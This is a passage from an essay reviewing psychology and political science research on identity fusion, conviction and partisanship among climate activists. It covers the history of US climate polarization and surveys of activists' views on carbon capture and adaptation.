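| 6 | Abortion, Spain | 197 | 0.24 | None |

Fusion was the best predictor overall, although in the third study it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Together, the three measures accounted for only 12% to 28% of the variation in willingness to sacrifice.

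None of the studies found an interaction between the three. Sacred values did not matter more among fused people, which counts against the devoted-actor model. But the evidence is not strong, because a study of about 100 people can easily miss an interaction, and the participants were answering questions at home rather than facing an enemy. Martel and colleagues point out that sacred values did predict costly sacrifices among fighters in Iraq.

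The wording of the questions may also have favoured fusion. People who agree that "I am one with my position on gun control" probably like dramatic statements, which may be why they also agree that they would die for it. Many calmer people would say that their position rests on principle. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have shown only that their fusion scale is a better instrument than the other two.

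The Spanish study included an experiment on feedback. A week or more after participants filled in a questionnaire, researchers falsely told some of them that a panel of psychologists had found them mistaken about their own character, such as how shy or stubborn they were. The coefficient for fusion was 0.43 among these participants and 0.14 among those who received no feedback. The coefficient for moral conviction was 0.68 with the feedback and 0.06 without it.

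Although the feedback was unrelated to abortion, it strengthened the link between commitment to that cause and willingness to fight for it. Telling activists they misunderstand their own motives might have a similar effect. But the researchers never argued with participants about abortion, so the experiment doesn't show how committed people respond to evidence about their cause.

### Whether fusion is more than strong identification

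Varmann and colleagues combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants in a meta-analysis. They tested how well fusion with a group or person predicted extreme support for it, which usually meant saying that one would fight, die or make sacrifices. The average correlation was 0.50 for fusion and 0.37 for social identification. Based on the squares of these correlations, fusion accounts for about 25% of the variation in extreme support and social identification for about 14%.

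Fusion probably does have some advantage over identification. However, Varmann and colleagues, some of whom helped to create fusion theory, report a result that casts doubt on it. Fusion had a clear advantage in published studies and none in unpublished ones. Journals may have preferred studies in which fusion did better, or the unpublished studies may have been of lower quality. When the researchers compared only the 30 studies that had measured both, fusion was ahead by 0.48 to 0.37, and publication made no significant difference. This comparison is fairer because the same people answered both measures about the same groups.

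It is harder to say how much of that advantage comes from the wording. One common identification scale, which includes the statement "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult", predicted extreme support about as well as the best fusion scale. This scale may actually measure fusion, or fusion may just be strong identification described in stronger words. The psychologist Vivian Vignoles has argued that a feeling of oneness with the group was always central to the idea of identification. Most surveys of climate activists have measured identification, so if Vignoles is right, they may have missed little by leaving out fusion.

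Varmann and colleagues acknowledge that even the correlation of 0.50 is probably too high. Most of the studies surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports, so a third factor could have produced both fusion and willingness to sacrifice. Results also varied widely between studies, and 85 of the 106 came from Spain or the United States.

Across seven studies, identity fusion had an average correlation of 0.61 with extreme protest, higher than its correlation with willingness to fight or die. People can also fuse with groups they don't belong to, as some left-wing students have with Kurds and Palestinians. A climate activist in London could in principle be fused with people in Bangladesh she has never met.

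### Fusion can fade

Fusion theorists originally thought fusion was nearly irrevocable. Varmann and colleagues describe a study of how Spaniards reacted to bad news about their country, including a corruption scandal in the royal family. Average fusion with Spain fell, but the people most fused before the news still tended to be the most fused afterward.

Later evidence suggests that strong fusion can be a temporary response to a crisis. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country was 2.31 in 2019, rose to 2.72 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. In an experiment, drawing people's attention to the pandemic also increased fusion. Surveys in Ukraine similarly found that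 fusion with the country and with democracy was higher a month after the war began than a month before it, but had fallen again eight months later.

Bautista and colleagues surveyed different people each year, so they can't tell whether any individual's fusion faded. The rise was also small, less than half a point on the scale. Still, if movements respond as countries do, a flood or a wave of arrests could temporarily increase fusion among activists, and a survey taken then would overstate how fused they usually are.

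### Surveys of climate activists and their supporters

Three surveys asked people in or near the climate movement about commitment and protest. All three measured group identification and two also measured moral conviction, but none measured identity fusion.

Furlong and Vignoles (2021) surveyed 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists for *Social identification in collective climate activism*. The data fitted two paths to participation. In the first, people with stronger moral convictions were angrier, angrier people identified more with Extinction Rebellion, and those who identified more took part more. In the second, people who identified more with people throughout the world believed more strongly that their own participation makes a difference, and this belief was linked to stronger identification with the group and, in turn, to taking part more. Fear, guilt and hope did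 not significantly predict participation.

These results suggest that people who care about principle join in partly because they come to see the group as their own. But a single survey can't show the order of events, and going on a march may well strengthen both a person's convictions and their sense of belonging. Furlong and Vignoles call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

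Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey about state repression of protest, *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*. They invited all 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list and analysed 1,375 responses, fewer than 1% of those invited. The respondents were not necessarily active members, and with a median age of 63, they were much older than the crowds at the group's protests. About a third said they had been under surveillance as climate protesters, and 13% said police had arrested them.

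Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues measured identification with the climate protest movement using two statements, and asked people how willing they were to take part in lawful protest and in unlawful protest, which ranged from blocking streets to damaging property. Identification only weakly predicted willingness to protest unlawfully, with a standardized coefficient of 0.09 (0 means no relationship). This fell to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for people's experience of repression, meaning surveillance, arrests, fines and jail. Repression had a coefficient of 0.31. The researchers also tested whether it had a stronger effect on people who identified more with the movement, and found no sign that it did.

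They interpret the link between repression and rule-breaking as a sign that punishment motivates committed activists, but note that their data can't show causes. A simpler explanation is that people who have broken the law at protests are more likely both to have been arrested and to break it again. The survey asked about past involvement but did not separate lawful from unlawful protest, so the analysis can't rule out this explanation. The weak result for identification may also be misleading, because the average score was 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for differences between people.

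In *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 1,427 ordinary Australians who said they supported action on climate change. They measured moral conviction and, with a single question, identification with people who shared the respondent's views on climate change. Both predicted intentions to join conventional protest fairly well, with standardized coefficients of 0.21 and 0.23. For radical action, meaning lawbreaking or violence and support for groups that engage in it, the coefficients were only 0.06 and 0.12.

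The best predictor of radical intentions was collective victimhood, the belief that supporters of climate action have suffered more than its opponents. People with stronger radical intentions also felt warmer towards opponents of climate action and were somewhat less convinced that humans are changing the climate. These findings fit poorly with the stereotype of radicals as dogmatic believers who hate the other side.

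But only 56 participants scored above the midpoint of the scale for radical intentions, and almost half gave the lowest possible answer to every question on it. With so few radicals, careless answers could have affected the result. Someone who ticked the middle box throughout would appear unusually willing to break the law and unusually doubtful about climate change. Hornsey and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. On average, the 56 still believed in human-caused climate change, scoring 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.1 for everyone else.

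Hornsey and colleagues do not expect their findings to apply to organized groups such as Extinction Rebellion, where members influence one another and where conviction and identification seem to matter more. Furlong and Vignoles's contrasting findings support this, though differences between the two surveys' questions may also explain some of the contrast.

The Australian survey questioned people three times over a year, an important advantage over the other two. When people's intentions to take part in conventional protest rose, their moral conviction, anger and identification tended to rise afterwards. The reverse pattern was much weaker. Of the attitudes tested this way, only a belief that the movement could succeed predicted a later rise in those intentions. So some of activists' conviction may result from their activism, and critics who see strong conviction as the reason people became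 activists may have the order wrong.

### Bonding with humanity

Lukas Reinhardt and Harvey Whitehouse are among the few researchers who have measured identity fusion in connection with climate change. They studied fusion with humanity as a whole, and their participants were members of the public rather than activists.

*What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?* (Reinhardt and Whitehouse, 2025) tested four short speeches recorded by Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister. They differed only in the middle paragraph, which appealed to scientific evidence, to the injustice of climate change, to experiences that people everywhere share, or to humanity's common ancestry. The 2,705 participants, from the United States, Britain and South Africa, chose one of five pictures of overlapping circles to show how fused they were with humanity, and decided how much of a possible £10 lottery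 prize to give to a climate charity. A control group did both before watching a speech.

All four speeches increased both fusion and donations. The speech about common ancestry increased fusion the most, but it did not raise more money than the others. In the control group, the correlation between fusion and donations was only 0.14, so fusion accounted for about 2% of the variation in donations. People who chose the picture with the least overlap gave £2.08 on average, and those who chose the picture with the most gave £3.44. Because this link was so weak, any extra donations from the ancestry speech would have been hard to detect.

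In an earlier British version, in which Whitehouse gave the speeches, participants could also sign a petition for more ambitious government action on climate change. Many were willing to sign, and the proportion was about the same whichever speech they had watched. The researchers concluded that the speeches were unlikely to change deeply held beliefs about policy. A stronger bond with humanity may lead people to give more money without changing what they think governments should do.

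Their earlier study, *Why care for humanity?*, suggests that fusion need not divide people. Americans who watched a talk about humanity's shared ancestry became more fused with humanity, their fellow Americans and supporters of the opposing political party. They then split money more equally between Democrats and Republicans.

### Commitment is not the same as closure

These studies predict what people say they would do or give up for a cause, such as dying, going to jail or donating money. None of them gave activists evidence about carbon capture or reactor safety and recorded whether they changed their minds. So even if climate activists were strongly fused with their movement, this would not show that they reject evidence.

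Strong commitment and an open mind can go together. A doctor who risks her life to treat Ebola patients will usually stop using a drug that fails in a trial, because she is committed to her patients rather than to the drug. Similarly, someone fused with humanity has good reason to want any technology that limits warming, even one that other activists dislike. A person fused with a campaign group that has opposed that technology for twenty years would find evidence that it works less welcome.

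People are probably most at risk of closure when they are fused with a position. Martel and colleagues measured this kind of fusion, and argue that such people would find it hard to leave a cause because they would have to give up part of themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers did not try to change anyone's position on guns or abortion.

Some identities may even help people accept unwelcome evidence. Members of Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a mainly British group, are scientists as well as activists, and a scientist who dismisses a sound study because of its conclusion violates the standards of the profession. Only research could show whether this makes them more open to such evidence than other activists, since they could also use their training to find faults in studies they dislike.

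To test directly for motivated reasoning, researchers would first measure how strongly activists are fused, with what, and how confident they are in a claim such as "new reactors delay the closure of coal plants". Half would then read a strong study that supports the claim, and half an equally strong study that contradicts it. The researchers would compare fused and less fused activists who started with the same confidence, because confident people should change their minds less whether or not they are fused. If the fused activists adjusted their confidence normally after the welcome study but barely changed it after the unwelcome one, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

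## How climate change became a partisan issue, and what that does to evidence

Most experiments on how loyalty affects people's response to climate evidence have used ordinary Americans, because Republicans and Democrats disagree so sharply about the subject. This is an example of polarization, in which people divide into opposed camps, usually parties, and come to distrust the other side. The disagreement is fairly recent, so long-standing conservative and liberal values can't fully explain it.

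### From agreement to Kyoto

Jeffrey Heninger traced the history in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a report for the research group AI Impacts. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, that the country spent too little on the environment. Concern then grew in both parties, but faster among Republicans, closing the gap by the end of the 1980s. The gap reopened in the 1990s as Republican support fell. When Gallup asked people whether global warming would seriously threaten their own way of life, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

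Conservative leaders had supported some ambitious environmental measures. Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation, but he backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988. His administration also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarize climate science. Margaret Thatcher raised climate change at the United Nations in 1989. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change with so little controversy that the vote count was not recorded.

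Heninger attributes the split mainly to alliances. As a Democratic congressman in the 1980s, Al Gore led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat of 1988, environmental groups made climate change a main cause, partly because cutting emissions also served older aims such as saving energy and protecting forests. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, said openly that energy conservation would be right even if the theory of global warming was wrong. His argument was reasonable, since a policy with several benefits is less risky. But anyone who already disliked the policy could take it as evidence that the science was a pretext.

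In 1992 Gore became Bill Clinton's running mate, and the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed them. The next year, the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, a tax on energy measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit hardly any carbon dioxide. The administration offered exemptions to particular industries to win support, which encouraged others to ask for them too, and it eventually settled for a much weaker tax on gasoline. In 1994 the Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, helped by opposition to the BTU tax and gun control and by Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign.

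Before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol negotiations, the Senate resolved unanimously that it would not support a treaty that limited emissions in developed countries but not in developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to save the talks, and the resulting treaty limited emissions only in developed countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. The administration promoted the treaty to the public while conservative think tanks campaigned against climate policy. Surveys before and after the debate found little change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

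In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger argues that environmentalists should have courted rising Republicans as well as Gore. He also thinks that lost fights over badly designed bills gave opponents something to rally against, though he considers fossil fuel companies' choices more blameworthy than environmentalists'.

In *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts that Clinton and Gore may share the blame but sees little evidence against the movement itself. The critic objects that Heninger describes few decisions by environmental organizations in those years and doesn't work out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The critic also suggests that the split may have been inevitable once climate policies threatened the profits of powerful companies. The critic seems to be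 right about the movement's role, since Democratic politicians made most of the decisions in Heninger's history and activists might not have been able to stop them.

### Industry, party leaders and unwelcome remedies

There is a strong case for blaming industry for the partisan divide in the 1990s. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and donations to politicians. Conservative think tanks used industry money to hire scientists who doubted that climate change was a serious problem. After 1994, Congress invited about as many of these sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to its hearings, and newspapers began to cover the subject as an open scientific dispute. The coalition disbanded in 2001, and the mainstream press stopped treating the two sides as equals a few years later, but the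 gap between the parties kept growing. Although some companies continued to promote doubt, something else must have helped sustain the division.

Party leaders are a likely cause of the partisan divide over climate change. Voters can't check climate models, so they tend to rely on politicians they trust and react against those they distrust. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage. Scepticism among Republicans was linked to messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. According to Big Think, Democratic messages in favour of climate science increased before Republican scepticism did, and changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages.

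This order of events suggests a backlash, but it could have another cause. A major climate bill, for example, would prompt speeches from Democrats and advertisements from oil companies at about the same time. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans that varied the party cue people saw, and the results supported the backlash explanation.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical of climate change than other conservatives, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general hostility to science would not produce this pattern. Conservatives seem to have learned their doubts about climate change from political debate.

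People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, which can be "more immediately threatening than the problem" (Campbell, quoted in Duke University, 2014). Psychologists call this solution aversion. Three studies in *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) found that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science came partly from a conflict between their values and the best-known remedies, such as regulation. A fourth study found the same tendency among supporters of gun control when the problem was crime.

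Republicans disliked regulation in the 1980s too, so solution aversion alone doesn't explain the timing. But the remedies changed from the Montreal Protocol, which restricted a small group of chemicals, to proposals like the BTU tax, which would have raised the price of most energy. The three explanations also fit together. Costly proposals gave companies and conservative politicians a reason to want the science to be wrong, think tanks supplied the arguments, and party leaders passed them on to voters who had never read a climate study.

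Those voters may not have engaged in motivated reasoning. A Republican who trusts her senator on taxes and crime may honestly assume he is also right about the climate. She has relied on a bad source and might change her mind if she had a better one.

### Other countries

Few other countries are as divided over climate change as the United States. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce its effects. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as anywhere else. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap. French and South Korean politics are bitterly partisan on other matters, so partisan countries don't necessarily split over climate change.

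But Pew asked about personal sacrifice, and people who would make the same sacrifices can disagree about a carbon tax or the science. An experiment discussed below found that English people with different values disagreed a good deal about climate risk, though less than Americans did.

### The price of an unpopular belief

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, sets out Kahan's theory of why people with different values draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on how much the climate harms them. But if the people around them treat that opinion as a sign of loyalty, they can lose friends, customers or standing in the community for holding the "wrong" one. So they do better to believe what their group believes, whether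 or not it is true. This is identity-protective reasoning, a form of motivated reasoning in which the motive is to keep one's place in a group.

Suppose a rancher in a conservative town would be $1,000 better off if the country adopted the right climate policy, and there is a 1 in 10 million chance that her opinion decides whether it does. Being right is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, which is less than losing a single customer would cost.

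Kahan and colleagues think people respond unconsciously to cues, such as who is speaking and what sort of person the argument seems to flatter, rather than making this calculation. Intelligence doesn't protect against this, because people who reason well are also better at finding fault with studies whose conclusions they dislike. Magnus, an econometrician, found that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do, which offers some support for the social part of the theory.

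An activist whose friends are all in the movement would lose more by dissenting than the rancher would. But if she cares about other people, she also has a reason to get the policy right, even if her influence is small. If the right policy were worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, and she valued their gains as much as her own, even a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about would be worth $30,000 to her. Few people are that impartial, but a committed activist has more reason than most to want to be right. She may also have real influence over her organization's position.

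Kahan and colleagues regard issues like climate change as exceptions. People of all political views tend to accept the best available evidence on most scientific questions, including those about antibiotics and power lines. Pennycook and two other psychologists likewise found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues.

### Trust in scientists, topic by topic

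If people protect their identities, liberals should also react badly to science that threatens theirs. *The Partisan Brain* (Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett, 2015) tested this in an online experiment with 1,518 participants, who thought they were evaluating an educational website. Each participant answered four true-or-false questions about one of six topics, then read a page that contained the correct answers. The researchers chose climate change and evolution to challenge conservatives, nuclear power and fracking to challenge liberals, and geology and astronomy as neutral topics. Participants then rated their emotions, how objective the page seemed, and their trust in the scientific community.

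Conservatives who read about climate change or evolution trusted scientists less than conservatives who read about geology or astronomy. Liberals who read about nuclear power or fracking also trusted scientists less than liberals who read about geology or astronomy. According to Ohio State University's *Both Liberals, Conservatives Can Have Science Bias* (2015), conservatives' negative emotional reaction was four times as large as liberals', and they resisted the facts more. Nisbet suggested that this may be because climate change and evolution get far more political attention than fracking and nuclear power.

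The researchers warned against treating the two sides as equally wrong. Liberals may be biased about some issues, Nisbet said, but "that doesn't mean they are wrong about humans causing climate change". Nisbet and Garrett (2015) added in their essay *Treating Science as Politics Does No One Any Favors* that the results do not excuse the well-funded campaign to misrepresent climate science.

They also reported a result that identity-protective reasoning doesn't easily explain. Liberals who read about climate change or evolution, where they mostly agree with scientists, trusted scientists less than liberals who read about geology or astronomy. Perhaps any politically charged topic reminds people that others distrust scientists, or makes scientists look like another political faction. If so, some of the lower trust after reading about nuclear power may have come from the controversy rather than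 from a threat to liberal values. Trust is also only indirect evidence of closure, since a reader can be annoyed with scientists and still remember that people near nuclear plants don't receive 20% more radiation.

A telephone survey of more than 1,000 people in New Hampshire seems to contradict the experiment. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Conservative and Liberal Views of Science* (2015) reports that liberals were more likely than conservatives to trust scientists for information on each of five topics, including vaccines, genetically modified organisms and nuclear safety. The gap was 55 points for climate change and 24 points for nuclear safety.

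Both results can be true because the survey compared liberals with conservatives, while the experiment mainly compared liberals who had read about different topics. A liberal might trust nuclear scientists less than astronomers and still trust them more than her conservative neighbour does. The survey is evidence, at least in one small state, against the idea that liberals reject nuclear science as firmly as conservatives reject climate science.

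### The same climate study with a different remedy

In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Kahan and colleagues also tested whether the proposed remedy could change how people judge the science. Their experiment involved about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. One group first read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. Another read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air or vessels that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. A control group read about traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, a composite of real ones, reporting that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought.

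The experiment compared people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom with people who favour equality and community. These groups disagreed less about whether the climate study was sound after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. But disagreement after reading about geoengineering was about the same as in the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that reading about it reduced the usual level of disagreement.

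The change was also small, and it went in both directions. Compared with the story about emission limits, the geoengineering story raised the hierarchical individualists' rating of the study by 0.17 standard deviations and lowered the egalitarians' by 0.20. Egalitarians, the group whose values are closest to those of most climate activists, found the same study less convincing when it came with a technological remedy. This is one of the few experimental signs that people concerned about the climate also judge evidence by the remedy attached to it. But because the comparison is with the emission limits story, part of the difference may come from the egalitarians' enthusiasm for those limits.

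They may also have had a fair reason for doubt. The story presented geoengineering as more effective than stricter emission limits, and Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015) objected that this bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to what advocates of geoengineering believe. An invented story can still show how people react to a remedy, but a reader who thinks scientists have recommended something rash may reasonably question their judgement of a climate study too. An accurate story, with geoengineering as a risky supplement to cutting emissions, might not have reassured the individualists.

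### Later tests

Later research casts doubt on the idea that the right presentation can overcome people's political identities. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2026 replication of a study on presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. In the replication, the appeals did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* describes a study that tried several ways of raising conservatives' trust in science. None worked, regardless of how strongly people identified with their political ideology.

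The largest of these tests, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026), tried the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects varied little between the parties. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus did most to convince people that the world has warmed.

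Republicans and Democrats both moved slightly in the same direction in response to these messages, as two people with different starting beliefs should when they get the same evidence. If Republicans were protecting their identities from climate science, they should have resisted the messages more than Democrats did. One possible reply is that people can be open-minded in an anonymous survey because their answers have no social consequences. A Republican might accept the consensus on a questionnaire but never mention it at church.

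*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested for a more selfish kind of motivated reasoning, in which people overestimate scientists' doubts about climate change to justify keeping money for themselves. Some participants could keep $20 intended for a climate charity, and 41% did. Others could only divide the money between two climate charities. Both groups then earned a reward for accuracy when guessing how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. The group that could keep the money did not guess higher. Its average guess was 33, compared with 36 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

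That experiment tested greed, not party loyalty. Stoetzer and Zimmermann point out that most research on party loyalty can't separate motivated reasoning from other ways of forming beliefs, because researchers can't randomly assign people to parties. The evidence that people follow their parties on climate change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so to protect their identities.

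### A divided country and a uniform movement

Critics of climate activists usually complain that people inside the movement agree with each other too much, which is a different problem from polarization. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a climate law. The parties are 50 points apart, but about one Democrat in seven disagrees with the party. A campaign group in which 99% of members reject a technology is far more uniform, and it could exist in a country where the parties agree about the climate.

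Even if every member weighs the evidence fairly, a group will also become nearly unanimous when those who come to favour the technology leave and people who already favour it never join. Voters can drift away from a party too, but joining a protest group takes more effort than voting, so its members are more likely than a party's voters to have chosen it for its views.

Polarization may still make a movement more uniform. Heninger complains that environmental organizations have adopted liberal positions on unrelated issues, which would put off conservatives who care about rivers. His critic replies that the report doesn't make clear how much this had happened by the time the parties began to divide.

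Partisanship also affects which sources activists believe. An activist who has spent years watching industry-funded groups mislead people about climate science has good reason to be suspicious when one of them praises a new remedy. But the remedy may still work, and she can find out by asking a scientist she trusts. If she won't accept the answer from anyone, her suspicion has become a refusal to consider the evidence.

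## Carbon capture and adaptation: what surveys of activists found

Few researchers have asked climate activists what they know about a technology they oppose. The main exception is *Protests and Policies* (Corry and Reiner 2020), which surveyed people at protest camps and party conferences about carbon capture. On adaptation, the best evidence is a large survey of people who marched in the September 2019 climate strikes, along with interviews with organizers in five European cities.

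### How carbon capture works

Carbon capture and storage is a way of burning fuel without releasing most of the carbon dioxide. Equipment at a power station or factory separates the gas from the exhaust. Operators then pipe it to an old oil or gas field or a deep layer of rock and inject it underground. The process can remove up to 90% of the carbon dioxide, but it does little to reduce other pollution such as smog.

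How much carbon capture helps depends on the fuel. If a coal plant produces 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and captures 90, the atmosphere still gains 10 tonnes. If the plant burns crop waste or wood instead, the crops or trees took those 100 tonnes out of the air as they grew, so capturing and storing 90 leaves the atmosphere with 90 tonnes less than before they were planted. This calculation leaves out emissions from farming and transport, and it doesn't hold if the wood comes from a forest that would otherwise have stayed standing.

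### Workshops at camps and conferences

Between 2009 and 2011, Corry and Reiner asked nine Climate Camps in western Europe to host a workshop. Five agreed, in Wales, Scotland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, while two refused and two did not reply. The researchers also held workshops at Green Party conferences in Edinburgh and Cardiff. At nearly all the workshops, an expert gave a short talk on carbon capture before a group discussion. Carbon capture suited the study because it was fairly new. Activists had not had decades to settle into fixed positions on it, as they had with nuclear power, and most large environmental organizations were neutral or ambivalent about it.

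The researchers collected questionnaires from 75 campers and 101 Greens, a small, non-random sample. At some events people chose this workshop over others, so it may have attracted those who already knew or cared about the subject. Campers suspected, correctly, that police had infiltrated the movement, so the researchers could not record the discussions and relied on notes. The answers are also now at least 15 years old.

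### What the activists knew

Only 10% of campers and 1% of Greens had never heard of carbon capture, compared with 64% of UK adults at about that time. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because at some camps almost everyone attended the workshop. Education must explain part of it, since almost 70% of the campers had a degree, compared with 24% of British people. In addition, 44% of the campers worked on environmental issues.

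Before the workshops, Corry and Reiner tested people's understanding of carbon capture by asking which of several problems it could reduce. The only correct answer was global warming. Only 7% of campers and 19% of Greens thought it could reduce water pollution, compared with 24% of Europeans in another survey. For smog, the figures were 28%, 31% and 53%.

Campers did well on these questions, but someone who dislikes carbon capture could also do well by answering "no" to everything, which is wrong only for the question about warming. Nineteen percent of campers said carbon capture could not help with any of the problems.

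The same weakness affects the study's most surprising result, which is that people who said "only radical social change" would solve climate change were the most likely to show a basic understanding of carbon capture. 51% of them did, compared with 34% of people who gave technology some role and 38% of those who gave it the leading role. About half of the campers and a third of the Greens chose radical social change, though some campers may have been repeating one of Climate Camp's key messages, which was similar. "Basic understanding" can't have required knowing that carbon capture reduces warming, because only 13% of campers and 11% of Greens gave the fully correct answer. That is too few to make up half of the people who chose radical social change, even if everyone who answered correctly was in that group.

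So the radicals may have scored higher partly because they doubted that carbon capture was useful for anything. With at most about 70 radicals in the sample, chance may also have contributed. The result is fair evidence that radicals knew at least as much as other activists, but weak evidence that they knew more.

### What they would accept

Corry and Reiner then asked whether people would use carbon capture in a plan to deal with climate change, first with coal and then with biomass fuels such as wood and crop waste.

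| Would use carbon capture | Campers, coal | Campers, biomass | Greens, coal | Greens, biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably | 10% | 35% | 20% | 32% |
| Not sure | 21% | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Probably not | 22% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Definitely not | 46% | 18% | 24% | 10% |

With coal, 68% of campers would definitely or probably not use carbon capture and storage, and 10% were willing to. With biomass, the share who were willing rose to 35%. The pipes, the storage site and the risk of a leak would be much the same for either fuel, so the campers who changed their answer can't have been objecting to capture or storage as such. Corry and Reiner think these campers understood that biomass could take carbon dioxide out of the air, which would mean they were paying attention to consequences.

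The campers moved more than the party members, whereas they should have moved less if radical commitment made people rigid. However, the campers had started out less willing, so they had more room to move.

The same change of answer could have a less flattering explanation. The person might have an absolute rule against coal, or might just think of wood as natural and coal as dirty. A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking about fitting the equipment to an existing coal plant that the law would close on a fixed date. A camper worried about consequences might accept that, but one who refused ever to help coal would not.

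The campers might also answer differently on biomass today, because the workshops took place before most of the debate about how much land such fuels would need and whether they would compete with food crops. More recently, campaigners including Greta Thunberg have objected to "net zero" targets because the promise of removing carbon later may keep fossil fuels in use now. Campers objected to carbon capture with coal for much the same reason.

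### Knowledge, values and political judgement

The campers' reasons varied in whether they were factual beliefs, values or political judgements. About a third of campers worried most about direct risks such as leaks, on which geologists can provide evidence. One wrote that there wasn't time for carbon capture to prevent a climate tipping point, a forecast that people can check against how quickly companies build the plants.

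A larger group, 45%, worried most that carbon capture would prolong the use of fossil fuels. At the Swedish camp, one participant compared it to staying in a violent relationship to pay the rent. This worry is mainly a political judgement, but it would be supported if governments that paid for carbon capture then closed their coal plants later than similar governments that didn't.

Other campers objected that the whole debate about carbon capture was about maintaining current consumption and "the political and economic system". This is a disagreement about values, so proof that the technology works would not answer the objection. It might strengthen it, since a technology that works would help the system survive. These campers wanted to change society as well as limit climate change, so they will seem irrational to a critic who counts only tonnes of carbon dioxide.

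About a third of campers (32%) said that carbon capture could not reduce global warming, compared with 10% of Greens, and this answer is the hardest to classify. Taken literally, it is false. But Corry and Reiner report that doubts raised in the discussions seldom came from technical misunderstanding. Participants expected companies to implement the technology badly and thought it would lock in fossil fuels. Perhaps these campers read "can it reduce warming?" as "will it, in practice?", but we can't tell from notes on a group discussion what each person meant by their answer on the form. Some of the 32% may have concluded that the technology doesn't work because they disliked it, which would be motivated reasoning. Asking separately whether a coal plant with the equipment emits less than one without it would have settled the matter.

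None of the radicals favoured nuclear power, and 94% would definitely use energy efficiency measures. The figures don't show whether this strong agreement came from facts, values or politics.

Of the campers, 82% trusted university scientists as a source of information, so they did not distrust experts in general. But 93% distrusted energy companies, which are among the main promoters of carbon capture.

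Corry and Reiner gave the campers questionnaires before and after the workshops, at most of which an expert explained the technology. Comparing the answers would have shown whether the talk changed anyone's mind, which would have tested how far the campers trusted scientists, but the article doesn't report a comparison. The study therefore shows what activists knew, what they would accept and some of their reasons, but not how they responded to new evidence.

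### Adaptation as surrender

Adaptation raises a different problem, because hardly any activist doubts that a sea wall can keep out water. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature* by Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), reports that policy experts considered adaptation an important option in the 1980s. Over the next two decades, many people who wanted emission cuts came to see it as a moral compromise. They feared that governments that could protect their citizens from warming would make less effort to prevent it. This is a moral hazard argument, which holds that people should avoid a remedy because it weakens the will to remove the cause. The commentary quotes a comparison with religious conservatives who oppose sex education because they think it encourages sex.

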